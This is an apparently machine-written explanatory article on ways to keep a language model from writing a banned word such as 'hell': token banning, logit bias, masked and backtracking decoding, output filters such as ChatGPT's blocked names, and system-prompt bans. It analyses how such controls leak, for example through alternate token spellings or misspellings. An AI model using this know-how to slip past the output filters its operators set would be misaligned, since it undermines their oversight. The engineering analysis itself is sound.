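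The f-word alone has eight entries. Six have a leading space: the plain lower-case, capitalised and all-capitals forms, and the forms ending in "-ing", "-ed" and "-in". The other two, one lower-case and one capitalised, have no leading space. Token numbers in this tokenizer follow merge order, so a low number generally means a frequent string. The plain lower-case form with a leading space is number 5,089, and the "-in" form is number 46,733, not far from the end of the vocabulary.

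Another word has five entries: " shit", "shit", " Shit", " shitty" and " bullshit". "Shit" with a capital and no leading space is missing, though the model would need that form to open a reply with the word. Either the vocabulary has no such token or the list omits it. The remaining words have one entry each, always in lower case with a leading space. The appendix gives 19 token numbers but only 18 strings, so one number has no visible match. These are small gaps in a toy experiment, but they show how easily a hand-made list goes wrong, even when the people making it have the whole vocabulary.

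A larger gap is that Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad only if it contained a listed token, so their measure would have missed a swear word written as two smaller tokens.

### How many sequences spell "hell"

The number of possible sequences is easy to work out. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and each gap either has a cut in it or does not, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide the string. "Hell" has three gaps and can be cut in eight ways:

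- hell
- h + ell
- he + ll
- hel + l
- h + e + ll
- h + el + l
- he + l + l
- h + e + l + l

With a leading space, "hell" has four gaps between characters, so there are 16 ways to split it into tokens. Adding the 8 ways to split it without the space gives 24 for the lower-case form. "Hell" and "HELL" also have 24 each, which makes 72 in total.

This figure is a maximum, because a sequence exists only if every piece is in the vocabulary. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary containing "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab". This vocabulary allows all four ways of cutting "cab", but without "ab" it would allow only three. Real vocabularies usually contain most of the short pieces. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 52 tokenizations of "Tokens" under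 Llama 2. The maximum is 64, because Llama 2's tokenizer adds a space before the first word.

The total grows quickly with a broader definition or a longer string. Allowing any mixture of capitals, as in "hElL", gives 16 case forms and up to 384 sequences. The "ö" in "Hölle" takes two bytes, so the word has six bytes and up to 32 sequences, not counting versions with an added space or different capitals. Geh and colleagues calculated that their paper's abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations.

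The engineers also have to watch for listed tokens inside other words. If a tokenizer cut "seashell" into "seas" and "hell", for instance, the token "hell" on the company's list would also be part of a harmless word.

### Why one spelling always remains

Deleting the whole-word tokens would still leave the other sequences that spell the word, because byte-pair encoding creates each longer token by joining two shorter ones, which normally stay in the vocabulary. In the invented example, deleting " hell" leaves " hel" and "l", which together spell the same string. Deleting " hel" as well leaves " " and "hel", and so on down to single bytes.

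The bytes let the tokenizer handle any text, including names, typing errors and scripts that were rare in the text used to build it. Computers store all text as bytes, so every swear word can also be spelled with them.

To make the lower-case word impossible by deletion alone, the engineers would have to remove every token that could supply its first letter: "h", "he", "hel" and "hell", and the same four with a leading space. But " he" is one of the most common words in English, and without "h" the model could no longer spell out an unfamiliar name such as "Mbah" letter by letter.

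### The probability of a word

Since many sequences spell the same word, the probability of the word is a sum. For one exact string, such as " hell", the formula is

P(string | context) = Σ P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × …

with one term for each token sequence t₁, t₂, … that spells the string. Each term is the chain rule applied to one sequence. The probability of the word is then the total over all the strings that the company counts as forms of it:

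P(word | context) = Σ P(string | context), over all the forms

This still leaves a problem at the end of the word. Most tokenizers attach the space to the front of the next word, so when the model writes " hell", nothing yet shows that the word is finished. The next token could be "ish" or "ebore". Pimentel and Meister found that many studies of how people read had ignored this when taking word probabilities from language models. Their correction is

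P(word | context) = P(its tokens | context) × B(context + word) / B(context)

where B is the total probability, at that point in the text, of all the tokens that begin a new word or end the text. The top of the fraction checks that the model really stops after "hell". The bottom makes the same allowance for the previous word, since the "the" in "What the" could have gone on to become "there".

Some invented figures show when this matters. In the earlier five-token example, " hell" had a probability of 0.70 after "What the", and every token in the vocabulary began a new word, so the denominator is 1. If a new word follows "What the hell" 98 per cent of the time, the word's probability is 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686, close to the token's 0.70. Now suppose a gardening text reads "In winter the border is full of", and the tokenizer splits "hellebores" into " hell" and further pieces. The token " hell"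 might have a probability of 0.30, but a new word would follow it perhaps one time in a thousand. If the denominator is again about 1, the probability of the word "hell" is only 0.0003. An engineer who looked only at the token's probability would overestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand.

Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses with the corrected formula. The conclusions stayed the same, but some measured quantities changed by a statistically significant amount.

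The engineers must also avoid counting the same text twice. If the company decides to include "hellish", and the tokenizer splits it into " hell" and "ish", the uncorrected probability of " hell" already contains the probability of "hellish".

For a short word after a known context, a computer can add up all 72 terms quickly. Longer strings are much harder, and Geh and colleagues proved that the general problem is #P-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. The chance that a word appears anywhere in a reply is also hard to compute. Zhao and colleagues could compute it exactly only because they limited the output to two tokens. They ran the model once to get the probability of a bad first token, then about 50,000 more times, once for each harmless first token, to get the probability of a bad second one. The same method would need about 2.5 billion runs for three tokens. For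 replies of normal length, it is more practical to generate many replies and count how many contain the word.

### How much probability the other sequences get

Most models see only standard tokenizations in training and, as one would expect, rarely produce others. Vieira and colleagues note that the probability of each non-standard sequence is typically small but never zero. Geh and colleagues found that Llama 2 puts nearly all of the probability of the word "Tokens" on the standard sequence and a tiny remainder on the other 51 combined.

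Chirkova and colleagues estimated how likely GPT-2 was to use the standard tokenization for each word-sized block of Wikipedia text. The probability was above 0.999 for 90 per cent of the blocks and below 0.5 for only 0.7 per cent, mostly rare, long words such as "temnospondyls" (a group of extinct amphibians). Ignoring the non-standard sequences usually changed the model's overall score by less than 0.5 per cent, though the change reached 1.6 per cent for Twitter posts and 2 per cent for transcribed speeches. The Twitter figure may be more relevant to chatbots, which write many informal sentences, but GPT-2 is an old, small model and newer ones may behave differently.

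Sometimes the standard tokenization isn't the most likely one. Gemma's tokenizer splits " tongueless" into " tong", "uel" and "ess", but Geh and colleagues found that, of the total probability the model gave to all tokenizations of the string, 47 per cent went to this sequence and 52 per cent to the more sensible " tongue" plus "less". This is unlikely to happen with a short, common word that has its own token, such as " hell", but it might with a compound like "hellhole".

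In an unmodified model, then, a handful of whole-word tokens should account for nearly all of the probability of "hell". But these measurements were made with every token available, so they don't show where the probability goes once the engineers ban those tokens.

Vieira and colleagues devised a method that rules out the non-standard sequences altogether. At each step, it checks every candidate token and gives zero probability to any that would make the text's tokenization non-standard. They did this to improve prediction, and it helped slightly. With the most exact version of the method, the average number of bits Llama 3.1 8B needed to encode a test sentence fell from 161.5 to 160.1.

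The check would be useful to the company because each string has only one standard tokenization. With three case forms, each with and without a leading space, the list would shrink from 72 sequences to six. However, the check made occasional errors because real tokenizers split text at spaces and punctuation before they apply any merges, and the researchers had to correct these errors with a list of exceptions. The check also doesn't stop "h3ll", which has its own standard tokenization.

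### How well models read the other sequences

One might hope that a model which wrote "hell" as " hel" plus "l" would treat the result as nonsense and go off course. The evidence is mostly against this, at least for English. Zheng and colleagues gave three chatbot-style models the same questions in different tokenizations and compared the results on 20 tests. The figures show how much of its normal performance each model kept, on average:

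| Model | Random tokenization | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The unusual tokenization helped on a few tasks. Llama's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5 to 73.5 per cent when each character in the question was a separate token, presumably because the separate letters were easier to count. The models still replied in standard tokens, so a homework helper that receives "hell" as four tokens is likely to write it as one.

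This ability depends on training. Zheng and colleagues found that base models, given a question tokenized one character at a time, produced garbled text with spellings like "haviin", as if imitating a writer who made typing errors. Most of the improvement came with instruction tuning. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining and compared its internal activity for different tokenizations of the same prompt. The differences shrank in most layers during training but never disappeared, and in the final layer the average difference grew. The model therefore processes "prob" plus "able" similarly, but not identically, to "probable".

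Unusual tokenizations hurt performance more in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages. With random tokenizations, average performance fell by 23.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. With one token per character, it fell by 41.0, 16.1 and 20.9 per cent respectively. The drops were largest in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. A model might therefore be more likely to become incoherent after writing "infierno" in an odd tokenization than after writing "hell" in one, although these experiments tested reading, not writing.

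### Models that work on bytes

Some models read and write single bytes instead of using a tokenizer. Their vocabulary needs only 256 entries, none of which is a word. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical token at about four bytes, so a byte model has to process about four times as many positions for the same text. Designs such as BLT, H-Net and ByteFlow reduce this extra processing by grouping bytes into larger chunks inside the network.

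Wang and colleagues trained plain byte models and compared them with models that used a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The byte models predicted text better when both kinds had the same number of parameters, but the token models did better with the same amount of computation. The byte models handled spelling far better. On a test of word manipulation, a byte model with a billion parameters scored 99.6 per cent, while a token model of the same size scored 76.4 per cent. However, *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* still describes byte-pair encoding and similar methods as the default.

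If the homework helper ran on a byte model, each string would have exactly one spelling in bytes, so the engineers would have six sequences to list instead of 72. Misspellings, other languages and the word's meaning would still be problems, and a byte model's skill with letters might make it better at writing "h3ll" on request. The engineers would also have no single token for "hell" to ban. The model writes a space, "h", "e", "l" and "l" at the start of "hello" too, and only the next byte determines which word it has written.

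## Blocking the word at the output

The engineers behind the homework helper can leave the model unchanged and block "hell" in its output. A block can act on a single token before the program picks it, on a string the model has just finished writing, or on a whole reply before it reaches the child's screen. A block that inspects more text makes fewer mistakes about what counts as the word, but it usually needs more computation or makes the child wait longer.

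### Banning tokens

The simplest block changes the logits. Several large providers let customers add a number of their choice to the logit of any token, a control known as logit bias. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, describe it as a fixed list of numbers, δ, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The program adds the list to the logits at every step:

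probabilities = softmax(z + δ)

The model's parameters stay the same. To discourage " hell", the engineers make its entry negative and leave the others at zero. Subtracting b from a token's logit divides that token's odds by exp(b). The lost probability goes to the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already had. The table shows the effect after "What the" in the invented five-token example.

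| Amount subtracted from the logit of " hell" | " hell" | " heck" | " doctor" | " data" | " sign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 100 | about 10⁻⁴³ | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Subtracting 100 effectively bans the word. The bottom row matches the n-gram table with its "hell" row deleted, except that one entry in δ has this effect after every possible context.

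Applying the same bias everywhere is also a weakness. Cohen and colleagues, who use logit bias to improve a model's answers to mathematics problems, call the method "deliberately weak". They show that the ideal correction to a token's logit generally depends on the prompt and the text so far, so a fixed list can match it only if each token's correction is about the same everywhere. The company would like a heavy penalty on " hell" after "Go to" and none in an essay on Dante, but logit bias applies the same penalty in both.

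Banning the token " hell" makes the model more likely to spell the same word from smaller tokens. Suppose that in some context " hell" has a probability of 0.90 and the fragment " h" has 0.002 (invented figures). After the ban, the remaining tokens' probabilities total 0.10, so the program divides each by 0.10, and " h" rises to 0.02. If "ell" follows " h" nine times out of ten, the chance of producing "hell" this way rises tenfold, from 0.0018 to 0.018. The ban still makes the word about fifty times less likely overall.

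Banning a token with probability p multiplies the probability of every other token by 1/(1 − p). The others barely change if p is 0.01, but become a thousand times more likely if p is 0.999. The leak is therefore largest where the model was most likely to write the word. The tiny probabilities researchers have measured for non-standard spellings in unmodified models understate the leak.

Blocking a word also makes misspellings of it more likely. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark of forbidden words in machine translation, in which models sometimes produced the banned word with a small spelling change, or a closely related form of it.

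The engineers could ban the fragments too, but that would also block harmless words. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer might split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" to stop "catatonic" also blocks every other word that begins with that token. With "hell", the damage depends on the tokenizer. In the invented tokenizer with four merges, " hello" is " hell" plus "o", so banning " hell" would also block " hello". A real vocabulary probably has a separate token for " hello", but "hellebores" could well begin with " hell".

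For one common word with its own tokens, banning the whole-word forms is still a reasonable quick fix. It takes a few minutes to set up and should remove nearly every occurrence, if the company can accept losing legitimate mentions of Dante's hell and a few garden plants.

### Masks that depend on the earlier text

A more selective program updates its list of banned tokens at every step. It tracks what the model has written, finds the next tokens that would complete a forbidden string, sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. For example, it would block "ell" after " h" but allow it everywhere else.

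Researchers call this locally constrained decoding. Companies mostly use it to make a model's output follow a strict format, such as JSON, a standard layout for data that other programs have to read. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, mention that OpenAI's programming interface uses it. They found that with Llama-3.1-8B, it made each token take only 8 per cent longer.

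Checking every token in the vocabulary can be much slower if the rule is complicated. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid most of the checks. The program draws a token from the model's own probabilities and checks only that one. If the token breaks the rule, the program removes it and draws again. This gives exactly the same probabilities as a full mask. For a rarely used word like "hell", the first draw would nearly always pass.

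Masking also depends on the model writing from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, and Dang and Ermon (2026) point out in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* that masking does not carry over to them, because tokens that are each acceptable can combine into a forbidden string.

Even in an ordinary model, a mask that follows the rule correctly can produce nonsense. Suppose the rule forbids "hell" only as a whole word. The mask must then allow the token " hell", because "hellish" and "hellebores" may begin with it. After "What the hell", the mask removes every token that would end the word there. Those tokens had 98 per cent of the probability in the earlier invented figures. Continuations such as "ish" and "hole", which had the other 2 per cent, now share all the probability, so the helper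 writes something like "What the hellhole".

Lipkin and colleagues give a similar example, with a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model could write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but it would then have no sensible way to continue.

### Why blocking one step at a time distorts the text

These failures raise the question of what the probabilities ought to be once some texts are out of bounds. The usual answer is that the acceptable texts should keep their original proportions:

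P(text | rule) = P(text) / P(all texts that obey the rule)

A mask that works one token at a time does not achieve this, as Dang and colleagues show with a small example. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so all eight strings are equally likely. The rule is that the string must contain exactly one 1. Only 001, 010 and 100 obey it, so each should have a probability of 1/3.

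With step-by-step masking, the first digit can be either 0 or 1, since both can still lead to an acceptable string, and each has a probability of 1/2. If it is 1, the other two digits must be 0, so 100 has a probability of 1/2. If it is 0, the second digit can again be either 0 or 1, and it determines the third, so 001 and 010 have a probability of 1/4 each. The mask cannot take into account that only one of the three acceptable strings begins with 1.

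The effect can be much larger in real use. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) describes a model completing a line of code to find the rank of a matrix (a basic quantity in linear algebra). The programming library had moved the function, so its old name no longer worked, and a mask blocked names that did not exist.

| Function name | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|
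| matrix_rank (the old name) | 57.44% | 0 |
| linalg.matrix_rank (the correct name) | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| matrix_power (a different calculation) | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The first token, "matrix", had a probability of 60.46 per cent, and the mask allowed it because some valid names begin with it. Once the model had written "matrix_", the token "rank" had 99.59 per cent of the probability. The mask removed "rank", and nearly all the probability went to "power", which completes the name of a different function and had at most 0.41 per cent before.

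Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a formula for the distortion. Let αₜ be the total probability of the acceptable tokens at step t. Each step of masking divides by αₜ, so for any text that obeys the rule

P(text with masking) = P(text) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₘ)

In the three-digit example, every string starts with a probability of 1/8, and masking divides that by the product of the string's α values. For 100, the values are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the product is 1/4 and the new probability is 1/2. For 001, they are 1, 1 and 1/2, so the product is 1/2 and the new probability is 1/4. If the product were the same for every acceptable text, their proportions would not change. Because it differs, masking raises the probability by the largest factor for the texts in which the mask removed the most probability.

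This is how the model comes to write "What the hellhole". Before masking, " hell" had a probability of 0.70 after "What the", and only 2 per cent of that, or 0.014, led to longer words such as "hellhole". Adding the 0.30 for other next tokens gives texts that obey the rule a total probability of 0.314. The longer words should therefore get 0.014/0.314, or about 4.5 per cent, but the mask gives them 70 per cent.

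Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at a single step as log(1/αₜ), where αₜ is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens, and show that it adds up over the text. In one of their examples, the required format ruled out about 99 per cent of the vocabulary, and α stayed below 0.53 at every step. They cite earlier studies in which strict formats reduced performance by 10 to 30 per cent. Banning one word should do far less harm. If "hell" has a probability of one in ten thousand, the distortion at that step is 0.0001. The distortion is large only at the few steps where the word was likely. For example, it is 2.3 when the mask removes a probability of 0.90.

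### Correcting the distortion

One exact correction, called rejection sampling, is to let the model finish its reply and start again from scratch if the reply contains the word. Nothing interferes with the model while it writes, so the replies without the word keep their original probabilities relative to one another. If a reply avoids the word with probability Z, this method takes 1/Z attempts on average.

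Dang and colleagues dismiss this method for complicated formats, where nearly every attempt would fail. For a rare word it takes surprisingly few attempts. At the invented rate used earlier, one in ten thousand per token, about 90 per cent of 1,000-token replies would be free of "hell", so the helper would need 1.1 attempts on average. It would need far more for a question about Dante's *Inferno*. If only one reply in 200 avoided the word, the average would be 200 attempts. The child also can't start reading until the program has checked the whole reply.

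A second correction keeps the mask but uses weights to undo its effect. The program writes several replies in parallel and weights each one by the product of its α values, which cancels the division in Reddy and colleagues' formula. In the three-digit example, 100 has masked probability 1/2 and weight 1/4, while 001 and 010 each have masked probability 1/4 and weight 1/2. The product is 1/8 for all three strings, so they are equally likely again.

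In practice the program applies the weights as it generates the replies, a method called sequential Monte Carlo. After each step it draws a new set of partial replies from the current ones, so those with low weights tend to disappear and those with high weights tend to multiply. A reply that began "What the hellhole" would have a weight of 0.02 and would usually be replaced by one that began "What the heck". Running more replies in parallel brings the results closer to the correct proportions but takes more computation.

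Dang and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed by estimating how likely each partial reply is to end up obeying the rule. They make these estimates with a small statistical model trained to imitate the language model. On a test in which Llama-3.1-8B had to write correctly formatted commands, their method was right 70.5 per cent of the time with four parallel replies, while ordinary masking reached 69.7 per cent with sixteen. But the four-reply version took about ten times as long per token as the unconstrained model.

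Li and colleagues' system, AdapTrack, goes back and changes its earlier choice instead. When it finds that "rank" is unavailable after "matrix_", it calculates that "matrix" should have had a probability of 0.55 per cent, not 60.46. It therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9 per cent, and otherwise deletes it and picks a different first token. This improved accuracy over ordinary masking by up to 361 per cent on a set of problems designed around moved functions, up to 39 per cent on similar code from real projects, and up to 8 per cent on general programming tests. The last figure is probably the best guide to how much the distortion matters on tasks that weren't chosen to expose it.

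Reddy and colleagues let the model write a first draft without the mask, then add the draft to the context and apply the mask to a second version. With this method, the score of a one-billion-parameter model rose from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent on school mathematics problems with a strict answer format. The method seems poorly suited to blocking a word, though, because a draft containing "hell" would probably make the word more likely the second time.

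### Backtracking

The Antislop sampler, which Paech and colleagues developed, also goes back, but it waits until the whole forbidden string has appeared. They built it to remove "slop", the stock phrases that make a text recognisable as the work of a language model. In stories by Google's Gemma-3-12B, for instance, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common as in human writing. The sampler works from a list of words, phrases and more general patterns:

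1. The model writes as usual, and the program saves the probabilities at each position.
2. After each token, the program searches the text for anything on the list.
3. If it finds a match, it deletes the text back to the first token of the match.
4. It lowers the saved probability of that token and picks again at the same position.
5. If it picks the same token again, it lets the match stand and ignores it from then on, which prevents an endless loop.

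The search works on characters, so nobody has to list token sequences. It ignores capitals and accepts a match only if no letter or similar character comes directly before or after it. In Paech and colleagues' example, "cat" on the list does not match "cation". A single entry for "hell" would therefore cover all 72 token sequences from the earlier count without matching "hello", "hellish" or "seashell". It would also match "hell-bent", because a hyphen counts as punctuation.

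Backtracking also interferes less with fragments than token banning does. If the model spells the word as " h" plus "ell", the program lowers the probability of " h" at that one position and leaves it unchanged everywhere else.

The engineers can choose how strongly to discourage the word:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1. At s = 1, the program divides the probability by ten billion, which effectively bans the word. At s = 0.2, it divides by 100. Paech and colleagues call the lower settings soft bans because the word can still appear where the model has no good alternative.

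In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list and s is 0.2. The model begins "The art of Tapestry", and the sampler goes back to the point before "Tapestry". That token had a probability of 0.99, and the next most likely, "Mural", had 0.0005. The penalty reduces the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The sampler also uses a rule called min-p, which discards any token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the highest one, in this case a tenth. "Mural" has only about 5 per cent of the new probability of "Tapestry", so the sampler discards it. Only "Tapestry" is left, so the essay stays on its subject.

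At the same settings, the probability of " hell" after "What the" would fall from 0.70 to 0.007. The most likely token would then be " heck", at 0.12, making the cut-off 0.012, so the sampler would discard " hell". A listed word can pass the cut-off at these settings only if its original probability was at least ten times that of the next most likely token.

That test measures how predictable the word is, and innocent uses are not always predictable. The soft ban might allow "hell" after "It will be a cold day in", because the word almost always comes next. In an essay on Dante, the sampler would remove "hell" where "the underworld" or "the inferno" would also fit.

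### How well backtracking works

Paech and colleagues compared their sampler with token banning on Gemma-3-12B, using 1,000 story prompts and lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. GPT-5 graded the stories for spelling, coherence, repetition and general quality, and gave the unmodified model 67.8 out of 100. The sampler removed every listed pattern and slightly raised the score. Token banning lowered the score to 28 at 8,000 patterns and made the stories repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. Paech and colleagues consider token banning unusable even with 2,000 patterns.

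The comparison is less relevant to banning a single word than to banning a long list. Token banning blocks the first token of each pattern. A list of several thousand patterns therefore blocks the beginnings of many ordinary words, whereas banning half a dozen tokens for "hell" would not. The test does show that backtracking can handle long lists, which the company would need if it wanted to block every common profanity and its variants. However, the patterns were clichés, and the judge was another language model. Paech and colleagues suggest repeating the work with human readers and with toxic text.

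They also checked whether the model could still use a listed phrase on request, by asking for a 500-word story that contained it exactly three times. At s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90 per cent of listed patterns from ordinary stories and still allowed the phrase when the prompt asked for it. That would probably suit a novelist, but the homework company may prefer a higher setting, because at 0.4 a child could get a story full of "hell" by asking for one.

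The main drawback is that the system slows down text generation. It produced 69 per cent less text per second with 1,000 patterns on the list, and 96 per cent less with 8,000. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases. The lists were far longer than most users would need, and the version they timed wrote text in chunks and searched only at the end of each chunk, so it discarded more work than necessary. They also developed a training method that avoids the slowdown. With only "hell" on the list, the program would seldom have to go back, and the slowdown should be slight. It would still have to hold back the last few tokens from the screen, or the child would see "What the hell" change to "What the heck".

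Backtracking keeps everything before the forbidden string, which can be a problem if the model has been working towards that word, as models can when writing a rhyme. If the first line of a couplet ends in "bell" and most of the second line leads up to "hell", the sampler can replace only the last word. Rejecting the whole reply would give the model a chance to write a different couplet.

### A filter outside the model

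A separate program can check the text after the model has written it, without access to tokens or probabilities. If it finds a forbidden string, it can replace the string with asterisks, ask the model for another reply, or cut the reply off.

A filter of the last kind became publicly visible in November 2024, when ChatGPT users noticed that the name "David Mayer" made the chatbot display "I'm unable to produce a response" and end the conversation. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza to the list.

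OpenAI confirmed very little. A spokesperson told *The Guardian* that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" (David Mayer) and kept it out of responses. The company removed that block in early December, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still caused the error. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about them.

We can therefore only infer why the other names were blocked. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, and Ars Technica suggests that the filter dates from that dispute. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley. But Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued, and the name of Mark Walters, who had sued, caused no error. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objects that Ars Technica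 was only speculating, like everyone else.

Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have his data deleted from ChatGPT. Techdirt guesses that OpenAI simply blocked his name. If so, OpenAI, like the homework company, had no entry to delete.

The evidence about where the block was is much better. Ars Technica found that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's programming interface or in the Playground, a website where developers try out its models. If OpenAI had trained the names out of the model, they should have been missing there too. The error message is also evidence against a token ban, because a model with a banned token continues with a different one.

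In an account reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025), Zittrain writes that ChatGPT sometimes stopped shortly before his name and sometimes after the first couple of syllables. He concluded that the behaviour was "coarsely tacked on to the last step" of the output and was not part of the model. He also passes on the plausible explanation that the timing varies because OpenAI checks replies as they appear, since holding back every reply for inspection would slow down a service whose replies are mostly harmless.

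The filter may have checked users' messages as well as ChatGPT's replies, since 404 Media found that typing one of the names was enough to cause the error. But a reply to a question about David Mayer would normally contain his name, so a filter on the replies alone could have produced the same result.

Like any other list of strings, a filter like this takes no account of meaning. Many people are called David Mayer, and Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list because a pupil had that name.

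If the homework company rents its model through a programming interface, it can't rely on the filters in the provider's own app and will have to write its own. A filter that checks each complete reply before the child sees any of it can guarantee that no listed string gets through, whichever tokens the model used to spell it. "H3ll" and "Hölle" would still pass unless someone had listed them. When the filter finds a match, requesting a new reply would be better than stopping with an error, since a child who sees "Abandon all hope" and then a sentence cut off at "the gates of" can probably guess the rest.

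## Telling the model not to say the word

The engineers could also add an instruction to the helper's system prompt: "Do not use the word 'hell'." This needs no token list or extra program, and the instruction can include exceptions that a string filter can't handle, such as "unless the pupil asks about literature". However, no part of the system checks whether the output follows the instruction.

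An instruction not to say a word is part of the model's context, and it changes the logits as any other text would. It usually makes the word less probable, because instruction tuning and the later stages of training made replies that follow instructions more probable. In the five-token example, the instruction might reduce the probability of " hell" after "What the" from 0.70 to 0.01 (an invented figure). It can't reduce that probability to zero, and the child's messages, which are part of the same context, can raise it again.

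The instruction also puts the word "hell" into a context that might not otherwise contain it. In ordinary text, a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, so the instruction could make the model more likely to write "hell". This is called the pink elephant problem, because it is hard not to think about a pink elephant when someone tells you not to.

### Semantic pressure

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often such bans fail in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot model with 7 billion parameters. The test used 2,500 prompts, each with one natural one-word answer, including idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts, common-sense questions and surreal sentences. Another language model answered each candidate prompt without seeing the intended answer, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched the intended one.

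Every prompt came in two versions. Both asked for exactly one English word, and the second also banned the expected answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model answered the second version of each prompt 16 times, for a total of 40,000 samples.

Rana's name for the pull towards the banned word is semantic pressure. It is the probability that the model would answer with the word if there were no ban:

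P₀ = Σ P(v | context) × P(the word ends | context, v)

The sum covers the word's forms, v, which differ in capitalization and in whether they start with a space. The second factor excludes longer words, so "Parisian" does not count as "Paris". The calculation is similar to the earlier one for the probability of "hell" as a whole word.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the banned word |
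|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a curve to the samples:

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The curve gives 1/(1 + exp(2.95)), or about 0.05, at P₀ = 0, and 1/(1 + exp(0.19)), or about 0.45, at P₀ = 1. In the earlier invented example, "hell" had a probability of 0.686 after "What the", and the curve gives 0.26 for that value.

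The ban therefore worked least well where the model was most likely to use the word, but it still had a large effect there. Words that the model would otherwise have written at least 80 per cent of the time appeared in 44 per cent of answers under the ban. The curve shows averages, and individual prompts varied widely around it.

### When naming the word backfires

Rana then computed the word's probability with the ban in place and compared it with P₀. For this part of the study, a prompt counted as a failure if the model's greedy answer contained the banned word. This happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts.

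The ban raised the word's probability in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes, or about 16 per cent of all prompts. About 41 per cent of those prompts ended in failure, compared with 22 per cent of the rest. The pink elephant problem is real in this model, but it accounts for a minority of the failures. In 40 per cent of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough. In the other 33 per cent, it made little difference.

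When the ban failed at low pressure, it typically backfired. It failed on only 62 of the prompts with a pressure below 0.2, but on those it raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. This matters to the company because most homework questions give the helper no reason to write "hell", and the ban would mention the word in every conversation.

At high pressure, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 when it succeeded and 0.19 when it failed. Part of that gap follows from the definition of failure, which is that the word stayed probable.

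### Where in the network the ban takes hold

Rana applied the model's output step to the running total after each of its 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, to find where successes and failures separate. This technique, the logit lens, estimates what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. Up to layer 21, the banned word had almost no probability in any group. Its probability rose in layers 22 to 27, and the ban's effect showed only in those layers. For high-pressure prompts, the ban cut the final probability of the word's first token from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures.

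The feed-forward layers pushed towards the banned word in both failures and successes, while attention pushed against it in the last few layers. In the final layer, the feed-forward push was 12.4 logits in failures and 9.7 in successes, and attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Together, these differences put the word about 3.2 logits higher in failures, enough to multiply its odds by 24 if the other logits stayed the same. Without the ban, the two groups looked nearly identical.

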